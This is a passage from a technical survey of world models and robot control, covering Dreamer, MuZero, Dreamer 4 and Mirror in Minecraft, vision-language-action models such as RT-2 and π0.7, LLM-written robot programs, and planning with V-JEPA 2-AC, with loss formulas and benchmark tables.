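The prediction term makes the representation keep enough information to rebuild the image, the reward and the flag. The other two terms compare q, the encoder's distribution over zₜ given the image, with p, the model's forecast of zₜ without the image. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and sg marks the one that each term leaves fixed. The dynamics term moves the forecast towards the encoder's output, while the representation term makes the encoder's output easier to forecast. The representation term has a small weight because an encoder trained too strongly to be predictable might drop details that the task needs. Both terms have no effect once the KL falls below 1, which also helps to prevent collapse.

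The critic matters because the rollouts are so short. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so 16 steps cover only 0.8 seconds. The critic learns to predict the return

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

where vₜ is the critic's own estimate and λ sets how much weight the rest of the rollout gets. At the last step, the critic's estimate stands in for everything beyond the rollout. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. The actor's loss makes an action more likely if its return exceeded the critic's estimate and less likely if it fell short, with a small bonus for randomness so that the agent keeps exploring.

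Dreamer beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. To find one, a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, although the agents played a version of the game with faster mining and simpler crafting.

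### MuZero's model without pictures

MuZero, an earlier agent from DeepMind, never reconstructs an observation. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions. The first turns the observations so far into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third returns a policy and a value for any hidden state. Training follows recorded games for five steps at a time and minimises

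Loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

where the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The target for the reward is the one the agent received. The target for the value is the game's final result or, in Atari, the next few rewards plus a later estimate. The policy's target comes from a tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves in the learned model and spends more time on the promising ones.

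Unlike Dreamer, MuZero plans before every move, simulating 800 continuations in board games and 50 in Atari. But because its policy learns to imitate the search, the trained agent plays Atari well even with one simulation per move. In Go, MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero, whose developers had supplied the rules. MuZero's median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier agent.

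A world model trained to predict rewards can ignore anything that doesn't affect the score, whereas one trained to reconstruct images has no such basis for choosing which details to keep. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* that their image encoder reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one game but missed the road tiles that mattered in another. They also point out that an encoder trained on rewards may need retraining for a new task. Rewards can be too rare to teach a network much. When Hafner and colleagues tested the parts of Dreamer's loss on 14 tasks, its performance depended mostly on reconstruction and less on predicting rewards and values. Dreamer outscored MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computation, so leaving out image reconstruction is not clearly better, even in games.

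### When a policy exploits its model

Training in imagination rewards a policy according to the model's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem with a level of the shooting game Doom in which the agent has to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. The level counts as solved if the agent survives for an average of 750 time steps. They trained a world model on random play to predict the next latent representation and whether the agent would die, then trained a small controller entirely inside that model.

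In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing. Even when a fireball had begun to form, the right movement made it disappear. This earned a high score in the model but didn't work in the real game.

The model predicted a probability distribution, so the researchers could make its world more random by raising a setting called the temperature:

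| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller got a nearly perfect score without learning to dodge, but did slightly worse in the real game than a random policy, which survived 210 steps. At 1.15, tricks that relied on a precise error in the model no longer worked reliably, and the controller did better in the real game than in the model. But confirming that 1.15 was the right setting required tests in the real game, and avoiding such tests is a large part of the appeal of training in a model.

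Errors in the reward model can mislead a policy too. Timor and colleagues prove that random errors average out over many rollouts but a systematic bias does not. If predicted rewards are off by at most ε per step, the predicted return can be off by as much as ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With Dreamer's discount factor, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 3.3 in the return.

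Dreamer's loop partly remedies this problem. An actor that exploits an error in the model does worse than predicted in the real game, and the model then trains on those results. Without new data, the problem tends to get worse as the policy improves. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

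Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated where it had little data. In Pong, for example, the ball sometimes teleported back into play after a point. They used signs of the model's uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated predictions, to decide what data to collect next. As few as 50 real trajectories were enough to adapt the model to an unfamiliar environment.

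### Diamonds from recorded play

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings by paid players. The agent did not play the game until its final test, so it could not collect new data during training.

A transformer first learned to predict the video's latent representations from earlier ones and the players' actions. Extra output layers then learned to copy the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model improved the copied policy. Each rollout started from a recorded situation, and a term in the loss penalised the policy for moving far from the copied one. This should limit exploitation of the world model's errors by keeping the policy near situations in the model's training data.

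The test consisted of 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. The agent received the screen image, controlled the mouse and keyboard, and followed a fixed list of sub-tasks. The table gives success rates for eight of the 12 milestones, alongside three policies that only copied recorded play:

| Milestone | Copying, from scratch | Copying, from Gemma 3 | Copying, from the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
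| Log | 97.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5% | 94.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 26.5% | 46.3% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Furnace | 16.2% | 42.4% | 51.1% | 58.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a vision-language model from Google, so the second column shows a vision-language-action model. Gemma 3 had far more pretraining than Dreamer 4's world model but was a worse starting point for copying.

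Much of Dreamer 4's advantage came before any imagined practice. Starting from the world model raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagined practice then raised it to 29.0%. Imagined practice made almost no difference for stone pickaxes. Learning to predict video seems to have given the network a useful representation of the game, as it did for Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, and imagined practice helped mainly with the later, harder steps.

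Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos and never made even a wooden pickaxe. That comparison is less informative because VPT did not receive the list of sub-tasks. Without the list, the policy trained from scratch by imitation made a stone pickaxe in only 8.8% of games.

### How many hours need action labels

All the recordings behind the diamond result included the players' actions. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained world models on all 2,541 hours of video but included the actions for only some of those hours. They measured how closely the predicted frames matched the real ones, on a scale where 0% is the score of a model trained without actions and 100% is the score of a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on one measure of image similarity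 and 75% on another. With 100 hours, about 4% of the total, it reached 85% and 100%.

What the model learned about actions also carried over to new places. When the researchers supplied action labels only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model reached 76% and 80% in two other dimensions, which look very different and appeared in its training data only as unlabelled video.

This is good evidence that a passive predictor needs few labels to become an action-conditioned one, at least when all the videos come from one game with one set of controls. However, the predictions covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and the researchers did not train an agent inside the 100-hour model. Even with a good world model, Dreamer 4 would still have needed some labels, because its policy began by copying recorded actions.

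### Results from 2026

Mirror, the agent in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), surpassed Dreamer 4 without training on imagined experience. It uses a passive video model to predict what an expert's screen would show next and an inverse dynamics model to turn that prediction into key presses and mouse movements. Mirror makes every prediction from the real screen, so errors don't build up from one plan to the next.

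With an inverse model trained on recorded human actions, Mirror obtained a diamond in 5.5% of 128 games, while Dreamer 4 did so in 0.7% of 1,000. Each figure comes from about seven successful games, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Ryu and colleagues attribute the gain to splitting the task between a video model and an inverse model, because the video model can learn both what to do and how the world responds from unlabelled video. But their video model has 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion for Dreamer 4, and builds on NVIDIA's Cosmos3, so its size and earlier training may explain much of the gain.

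Mirror can also learn without any action labels or rewards, provided it can play the game. Its inverse model starts out untrained and mostly chooses the wrong keys, but whatever happens on the screen correctly shows what those keys do, so the model learns from its failures. Added randomness occasionally produces the right action at a step where the agent is stuck. After 140 hours of play, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games, compared with 1.7% for the third version of Dreamer after the same amount. Mirror had not found a diamond by then, but it found diamonds after about 80 hours when the researchers replaced the video model's predictions with frames from an expert agent playing a copy of the game, so the video model was limiting its performance.

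LLMs have gone much further in Minecraft by writing programs. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) told four LLM agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents wrote 2,783 programs, got diamonds within two hours, and defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

The agents read their position, health and surroundings as text instead of from the screen, and used a software library instead of the keyboard to walk, dig and craft. They had to work out what to do and in what order, while Dreamer 4 and Mirror got the order of the sub-tasks from their developers but had to learn the movements. The win is strong evidence that LLMs can plan over long periods, but little evidence about whether they can control a body from images.

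### What games make easy

A game records every key press exactly, and the same key does the same thing in every world, whereas a robot's motor may not follow a software command precisely. Game data are also easy to collect because a program can run many copies of a game and restart them immediately. The Gemini agents died 605 times on the way to the dragon, and that many failures would be expensive when training a robot to carry cups.

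Minecraft also logs when a player obtains a diamond, so the reward is clear. Progress is slower on tasks that only a person can judge. Ryu and colleagues had Mirror learn from videos of people building an attractive waterfall and photographing it, and Mirror succeeded 36% of the time. It never built a village house, and neither did any other learned agent they tested.

Hafner and colleagues chose to work from recordings because a half-trained robot can be dangerous and it is hard to reset a real scene and score each attempt. They also trained Dreamer 4's world model on 180 hours of robot recordings. People could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects and flip over a bowl, but the researchers did not train a policy for a real robot inside the world model.

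## Robot trials of models that predict action tokens

Many of the learned models that control real robots were developed from LLMs. Engineers turn an LLM into a robot policy in two main ways. They can have the LLM choose the steps or write a program, and leave the movements to existing software, such as a function that grasps whatever is at given coordinates. Or they can train the network further until it outputs the movements itself, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA).

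### Cutting a movement into tokens

Suppose a VLA has to push the cup 5 cm, and commands along the direction of the push can range from −50 cm to +50 cm. Engineers can divide this 1 m range into 256 bins, each 3.9 mm wide, and give each bin its own token. The 5 cm push falls in the bin from 46.9 mm to 50.8 mm. When a program turns the token back into a command, it uses the middle of the bin, so the arm moves 48.8 mm. The rounding error is never more than about 2 mm. A movement described by seven numbers takes seven tokens, and the network learns to predict them with the same cross-entropy loss used for text.

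An error of 2 mm hardly matters when picking up a cup, but it would matter when inserting a tight-fitting plug. The bins are also smaller if each command covers a shorter distance. If a policy moves the hand at most 5 cm in either direction per command, its bins are 0.4 mm wide.

Speed is a bigger problem. Smooth motion may need 50 commands a second. At seven tokens each, that is 350 tokens, and the network has to run once per token. Successive commands are also nearly identical, so the network can reach a low loss by mostly repeating the previous command, without learning much about where the arm should go.

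In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence and its academic partners published FAST, a method that first compresses the commands. It rewrites each of the seven series of numbers in a second of movement as a sum of waves, from slow to fast, much as the JPEG format does with images. A smooth movement consists mainly of slow waves, so most of the values for the faster waves round to zero. FAST then merges common runs of values into single tokens, the way many LLM vocabularies merge common runs of letters. This reduces the 350 tokens to a few dozen, each carrying information that the one before did not. The network still has to generate them one at a time before the arm can move.

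Many newer policies avoid action tokens and generate the numbers directly, by diffusion or by a related method called flow matching. In flow matching, A is a recorded sequence of commands, ε is random noise of the same size, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network v receives the mixture τA + (1 − τ)ε, along with the observation o, and learns which direction leads from the noise to the commands:

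Loss = Σ ‖v(τA + (1 − τ)ε, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

To act, the policy starts from noise and takes perhaps ten steps in the directions the network gives. Each step adjusts all the commands in the sequence at once, so a second of movement takes about ten runs of the network's action layers instead of dozens or hundreds.

A squared-error loss would also give continuous numbers, but it averages movements just as it blurs predicted images. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a cup and half round the right, a policy trained with this loss would reach straight into the cup. Token prediction and flow matching both avoid this problem. Flow matching does so because different starting noise leads to different sides. A flow-matching policy does not generate its movements by next-token prediction, even if most of its network came from a next-token predictor.

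### From RT-2 to π0.7

RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, made vision-language-action models (VLAs) widely known. Google DeepMind trained it on web data and robot recordings together. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, 6,000 trials showed that this helped the robot deal with objects and instructions that were not in its recordings. In one well-known demonstration, the robot was told to pick up "the extinct animal" and chose a toy dinosaur. It probably learned what "extinct" means from the web data, not the robot recordings. OpenVLA followed in 2024, with 7 billion parameters, training data from 970,000 robot episodes, and weights that anyone could download. Both models divide the range of each number in an action into 256 bins.

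Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that performs a wide range of dexterous tasks as well as policies fine-tuned for each task do. The Decoder reports that those policies, which had been further improved with reinforcement learning, folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes. π0.7 also folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot for which nobody had recorded any folding, matching experienced human operators on their first attempts at the task with the same robot. A small world model that supplies π0.7 with images of intermediate goals while it works may have contributed to these results.

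The model's dependence on language is both a strength and a weakness. In an early experiment with an air fryer, π0.7 succeeded 5% of the time. A researcher spent about half an hour improving how the instructions explained the task, and success rose to 95%, according to an article in BusinessGhana. An ordinary behaviour-cloning policy could not improve that way without new data. But the robot could evidently already make the necessary movements, and a customer would not know which wording produces them.

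*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google system in which a vision-language model plans, follows progress and retries failed steps, while a VLA turns each step into motor commands. The system can work for several minutes on tasks that involve hundreds of decisions. Precise control depends on the hardware. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, which relays figures from DeepMind's own chart, reports success rates of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper and 40% for a ziplock bag task with a five-fingered hand.

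Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 and tested it on more than 200 tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in the right containers with 96% success. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket, a robot would place ten in a row correctly about 66% of the time.

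Tests by other developers report trial counts, but they have a different weakness because they usually compare an established model with the testers' own. In *LM-X* (2026), three models learned seven tasks from the same demonstrations on four kinds of real robot. *Beyond Actions* (2026) tested Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 on 11 simulated tasks that need dexterous hands. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) measured an ordinary VLA on a real arm as a baseline for models with added prediction.

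| Model | Test | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Seven tasks, four kinds of real robot | 140 | 36.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA) | The same seven tasks | 140 | 50.7% |
| LM-X (the testers' model) | The same seven tasks | 140 | 73.5% |
| π0.5 | Six simulated tasks with one arm | 900 | 63.7% |
| π0.5 | Five simulated tasks with two arms | 750 | 9.7% |
| Baseline VLA | Two static tasks, real arm | 80 | 61.3% |
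| Baseline VLA | Two dynamic tasks, real arm | 80 | 28.8% |

These rates are well below those in company announcements, partly because the tasks are hard and the models are older or smaller. π0.5 is more than a year old, and none of these trials tested π0.7 or Gemini Robotics 2.5. The differences within each test are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers. π0.5 did far worse when two arms had to work together, such as when assembling parts (1.3%).

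### Language models in charge of the whole robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) tested LLMs as a robot's planner, separately from the VLA that would carry out fine movements. The LLM directed a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands such as delivering butter. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The LLMs had the most trouble with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding. Models fine-tuned for reasoning about physical scenes did no better.

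Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones still struggle to control a body from moment to moment. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulated human body. At every step the model chose a simple skill, and separate software turned it into less than a second of full-body motion and handled balance. A wrong choice could still send the body into an obstacle. The best model succeeded 16.8% of the time, although recognising the target was not the main difficulty. The models failed because they chose the wrong thing to do next, not because of coarse action tokens or slow motor commands, since other software controlled the muscles.

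*WorldLeague* (2026) sorts 60 simulated robot tasks by the physical demand that decides success, because two tasks that involve delivering a cup may require different abilities. Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose LLM, ranked first of 13 systems, completing 13 tasks and scoring 28.6 out of 100 for partial progress.

### Programs that control robots

An LLM that writes a program doesn't have to choose every movement itself. The program could call one function to find the cup and another to find the table's edge. Since the cup's centre is 6 cm from the edge, the program could reject any push longer than 5.5 cm. This would keep the cup on the table without a learned world model, provided that the measurements were correct and the cup slid instead of tipping.

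Google researchers introduced the method in 2022 as Code as Policies. A program can only use the functions it has. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2023 result in which a system with a more flexible interface solved 90% of its tasks, compared with 50% for one that could only call ready-made skills. Early successes also depended heavily on the people who designed those skills. *CaP-X* (2026) therefore tested coding agents with low-level functions too, and found that the agents became much more robust when they could run a program, see what went wrong and revise it.

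Current agents write many of the missing functions themselves. The survey describes a system that uses Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and scores 99.0% on CaP-Bench, a set of manipulation tasks. In most attempts, the agent wrote its own code for measuring distances, processing images and controlling motion. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested general coding agents that programmed real robots as the robots worked, and reports success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight set-ups. The agents saved what they had learned in documents, and a weaker model succeeded more often after reading them.

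An LLM can score 99% on one benchmark and complete only 13 of 60 tasks on another because the tasks differ, and so does how much the robot's software already does for the model. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), coding agents' success rates depend on how abstract the interface is. An agent that can call "grasp the cup" has much less to work out than one that has to choose where each finger goes.

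Even good agents make spatial mistakes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, ran coding agents about 28,000 times on nine simulated tasks. One typical failure was picking up an object with a grasp that made it impossible to put down properly. Another involved soft objects, which change shape when handled. The agents that improved their programs worked out why an attempt had failed and rewrote only the relevant part.

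A coding agent can also train a policy instead of writing one. *Embodied First Exam* describes ENPIRE, a set-up in which agents repeatedly reset a real scene, run a policy, check the result and refine the policy. The finished policies, which controlled the arm without the LLM, reached 99% success on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins.

Warehouse trials give a better idea of how reliable this engineering is. *I changed my mind about world models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Ambi Robotics had agents analyse 500 incidents from its package-sorting robots. In about ten hours, the agents produced three candidate fixes, which Ambi tested in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two slowed the robots down. The third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet. The agents could not tell beforehand which fix would work, but two failures are acceptable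 if a company can get three candidates overnight and test them all.

Lorica argues more broadly that companies developing learned world models need to show what they add, because in related work the roboticist Ken Goldberg predicted the results of a robot's actions without one. Goldberg gave an LLM a physics engine (conventional software that computes how objects move) and a short video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar. The LLM built a simulation of the scene, and agents improved the robot's program inside it before the real robot ran the program. Lorica's argument is strongest for jobs in which the robot and the workspace stay mostly the same, and weaker for cloth, food or an unfamiliar kitchen, where the objects and forces that the physics engine needs are hard to specify.

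### Why the robots fail

Only some of these failures are related to tokens. The coarseness of tokenized numbers clearly limits precision, but today's LLMs often miss by much more. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) includes a simulated task in which a robot must push a plug into a socket, with an allowed error of 0.5 cm and 11.5°. In one set of attempts, Gemini 4 Argon ended with errors of 15.9 cm and 4°, and a DeepSeek model with errors of 12.4 cm and 10°. Both position errors are more than 30 times the width of a 4 mm bin. Two Qwen models finished exactly as far from the socket as Gemini did, so all three may have left the plug where it was.

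These models are slow partly because they generate tokens one at a time and partly because they are large. A chatbot's user can wait, but objects slip while a robot's controller is still computing, as *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on Physical Intelligence's models, points out. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) reduces the delay by having the LLM choose complete motions instead of every small step. Using a smaller network also helps. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes a VLA that runs 32 times a second on a single consumer graphics card and succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials on a standard set of simulated tasks. Delay may also explain the baseline VLA's poor results on dynamic tasks, although a faster policy would still need to anticipate where a moving object is going.

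Drift affects any policy that copies demonstrations, whether it outputs tokens or continuous numbers. Demonstrations by skilled operators include few unusual situations. Once a small mistake puts the gripper in one, the policy has few examples to follow, and its next action is likely to be worse. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the situations its demonstrations cover, and never returns to them. Over 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 commands a second, it spends an average of 107 steps off course. Over 1,000 steps, the average is 368, more than three times as many.

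This is close to LeCun's argument about LLMs, and it also assumes that errors are permanent. That assumption fits a cloned policy better than an LLM, because clean demonstrations contain few recoveries from mistakes, though engineers can add some to the training data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a routine in which its partners record demonstrations of a task, train a model on them and try it out on the robot. What goes wrong there determines which demonstrations they record next. One company needed four days of this before its robot could smooth the edges of small metal parts.

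That routine also shows how scarce demonstrations are. A general model reduces the number a new task requires, and Google needs fewer than 200 to adapt its smallest VLA to a new two-armed robot, but someone still has to collect them. Recordings of people can replace some of these demonstrations. The robot maker Figure had its humanoids tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, but in only 9% when the model had trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Such a large gain from more data suggests that the network's output format was not the main obstacle.

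Text and ordinary video also lack any record of force or touch. In one of Goldberg's trials, the robot ran a program developed in a physics engine rather than predicting action tokens, and it knocked over the metal bar because nobody could reliably tell the bar's mass from the video. A learned world model would have had the same trouble with the same video. A force sensor would help, and engineers could turn its readings into tokens as easily as they do joint positions, but the pretraining data would still contain almost no force readings.

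A success rate can't distinguish these causes from one another or from a failure to understand the instruction. Chen (2026) argues in *Position* that nobody has therefore verified that VLAs reason about physics at all, since a high score may come from recognising objects and matching them to familiar movements. Chen proposes varying the meaning of a task and its physical properties separately. For example, a researcher could reword the instruction while keeping the cup the same, then fill the cup with sand while keeping the wording the same.

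## Robot trials of models that plan by predicting consequences

A robot can plan with an action-conditioned world model instead of getting its movements from a VLA. It uses the model to predict the results of many candidate movements, then makes the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. This requires no trained policy, and a new task needs only a new goal. But the robot has to search before it moves, and it needs a sensible way to measure how close a predicted result is to the goal. In the trials so far, measuring closeness has caused at least as much trouble as predicting results.

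### How V-JEPA 2-AC learns

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a JEPA from Meta that several later projects use as a starting point or baseline. The model's training had two stages, and only the second involved a robot.

In the first stage, the researchers trained an encoder and a small predictor on more than a million hours of internet video with no action data. They hid parts of each clip and trained the two networks to predict the latent representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly followed those of the first to guard against collapse.

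The finished encoder has one billion parameters. It turns a camera image into a 16-by-16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell. This latent representation is meant to make the future easier to predict, and it contains more numbers than the image does, about 360,000 compared to about 197,000.

For the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters, V-JEPA 2-AC. They used less than 62 hours of data, in four-second clips of 16 frames, from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people remote-control a Franka robot arm at a table. The action between two frames is seven numbers, which give the changes in the hand's position and orientation and in the gripper.

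These recordings have no rewards or task descriptions, and some of them show failed attempts. Failed attempts are bad examples for behaviour cloning, but they show the results of movements as well as successful ones do.

With zₖ for the representation of frame k and ẑₖ for the predicted one, the loss is

Loss = (1/15) Σ ‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖₁ + ‖z̃₃ − z₃‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In the first term, which engineers call the teacher-forcing loss, the predictor always works from the real earlier frames, so its mistakes never build up. The second term is a rollout loss. Here the predictor gets the first frame and two actions, and has to predict the third frame's representation, z̃₃, from its own prediction of the second. This gives it some practice with the slightly wrong inputs that it will receive in a rollout.

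To see what the model had learned, the researchers trained another network to turn its predictions into pictures. They then gave the model the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed on a cup and once with it open. The predicted cup moved with the gripper when it was closed and stayed in place when it was open.

### Searching for a movement

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns this goal image into a latent representation, and the cost of a movement a is

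cost(a) = ‖predicted representation after a − representation of the goal image‖₁

The robot looks for a movement with a low cost using the *cross-entropy method*, a search that repeatedly guesses and narrows its guesses:

1. Draw 800 candidate movements at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on not moving.
2. Predict the result of each one and compute its cost.
3. Keep the ten cheapest, and replace the distribution with one that has their mean and spread.
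4. Repeat until there have been ten rounds, then return the mean.

If the goal image shows the cup 5 cm closer to the edge of the table, the ten best candidates in the first round might be pushes of 3 to 7 cm. The second round draws most of its candidates from that range, and after ten rounds nearly all of them are close to 5 cm. Trying every combination of ten values for each of the seven numbers would take ten million predictions, while this search takes 8,000.

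The robot makes the movement, which can be at most about 13 cm, then takes a new image and starts the search over. This is model-predictive control that plans only one step ahead.

Each search took 16 seconds on a single graphics card. For comparison, Assran and colleagues took Cosmos, a video-generation model from NVIDIA, and trained it further on the Droid recordings so that it accepted actions. With only 80 candidates in each of the ten rounds, Cosmos needed four minutes per movement:

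| | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per movement | 800 × 10 = 8,000 | 80 × 10 = 800 |
| Time per movement | 16 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Time per prediction | 0.002 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Planning time for 18 movements | 4.8 minutes | 72 minutes |

V-JEPA 2-AC was therefore 150 times faster per prediction. Picking up an object and placing it somewhere else took 18 movements, so with Cosmos the robot would have spent more than an hour planning a single attempt. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor is also smaller, with 0.3 billion parameters compared with 7 billion for Cosmos, so predicting latent representations instead of video explains only part of the speedup.

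Even 16 seconds is very slow compared with a VLA that sends 50 commands a second. The arm also waits for each movement to finish before planning the next, which works for a cup standing on a table but not for one rolling off it.

### Results against a policy and a video model

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid recordings, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a VLA from 2024 that can also take a goal image. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on all of Droid by behaviour cloning. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory, and tested Cosmos only in the second:

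| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | 60% | not tested |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | 70% | not tested |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
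| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate. With 8 successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The box-grasping results therefore don't show whether V-JEPA 2-AC or Cosmos is better. But in picking and placing a cup, V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 16 times out of 20 and Octo only 3, a gap too large to be chance.

Octo received the same kind of goal images, so the way people specified the task does not explain the difference. The result is still weak evidence about VLAs in general, because Octo is much older than models such as π0.7. The comparison with Cosmos is also weak evidence, because Assran and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and their search with it tried only a tenth as many candidates. That search may have missed good movements whose results Cosmos could have predicted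 correctly.

### What the people had to supply

For picking and placing, the robot received three goal images instead of one. The first showed the hand holding the object, the second showed the object near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The robot worked toward the first image for 4 movements, the second for 10 and the third for 4.

It needed these intermediate images because it planned only one step ahead. Suppose the only goal image shows the hand and the cup on the far side of the table. Moving the empty hand there makes the scene look more like the goal, while reaching for the cup first makes it look less like it. A one-step planner would therefore leave the cup behind. The person who chose the three images had already worked out the order of the steps.

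Longer plans would help, but they are harder to find. If a search considers 100 possible movements at each step, there are 10 billion possible five-step plans. Prediction errors also accumulate. When the researchers decoded a longer rollout into pictures, the cup ended up slightly lower than in reality.

The camera's position caused another problem. The model receives an action such as "5 cm forward" and has to work out from the image which way "forward" is. The robot's base is often out of view, which leaves the direction ambiguous. Assran and colleagues had the arm make random movements of about 5 cm and compared them with the movements the model inferred from the images before and after. The average error was about 1.6 cm. Most of the error was a rotation, which grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle.

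The researchers avoided the problem by trying several camera positions and keeping one that worked. Because the error is regular, a robot could probably measure it with a few random movements and then rotate every planned movement to compensate. The researchers suggested this correction but did not use it in their trials.

Replanning compensates for many such errors. In one test, the right movement was 10 cm, but the best-scoring movement was about 5 cm in the same direction, so the arm needed more steps. In the reaching tests it always got within 4 cm of its target, though handling a cup 2 cm from the edge of a table would need more precision.

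### More parameters and a hundred times the data

Meta and its academic partners have since tested how much the same approach improves with scale. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained eight predictors, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on top of one frozen encoder. Their training data came from 23 public datasets, which cover 12 robot platforms, including humanoids and simulated arms, and total 6,692 hours of recorded actions. That is more than 100 times the data used for V-JEPA 2-AC, which was at most 62 hours. The ratio may be higher, since Zholus and colleagues put that figure at about 26 hours.

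They wanted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of computation used to train it. With such a formula, developers can estimate what a larger model would gain before they pay for it. The error here is the average difference between predicted and real representations over a nine-step rollout, in scenes that were not in the training data. With C for the number of arithmetic operations in training, the formula that worked best was

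L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

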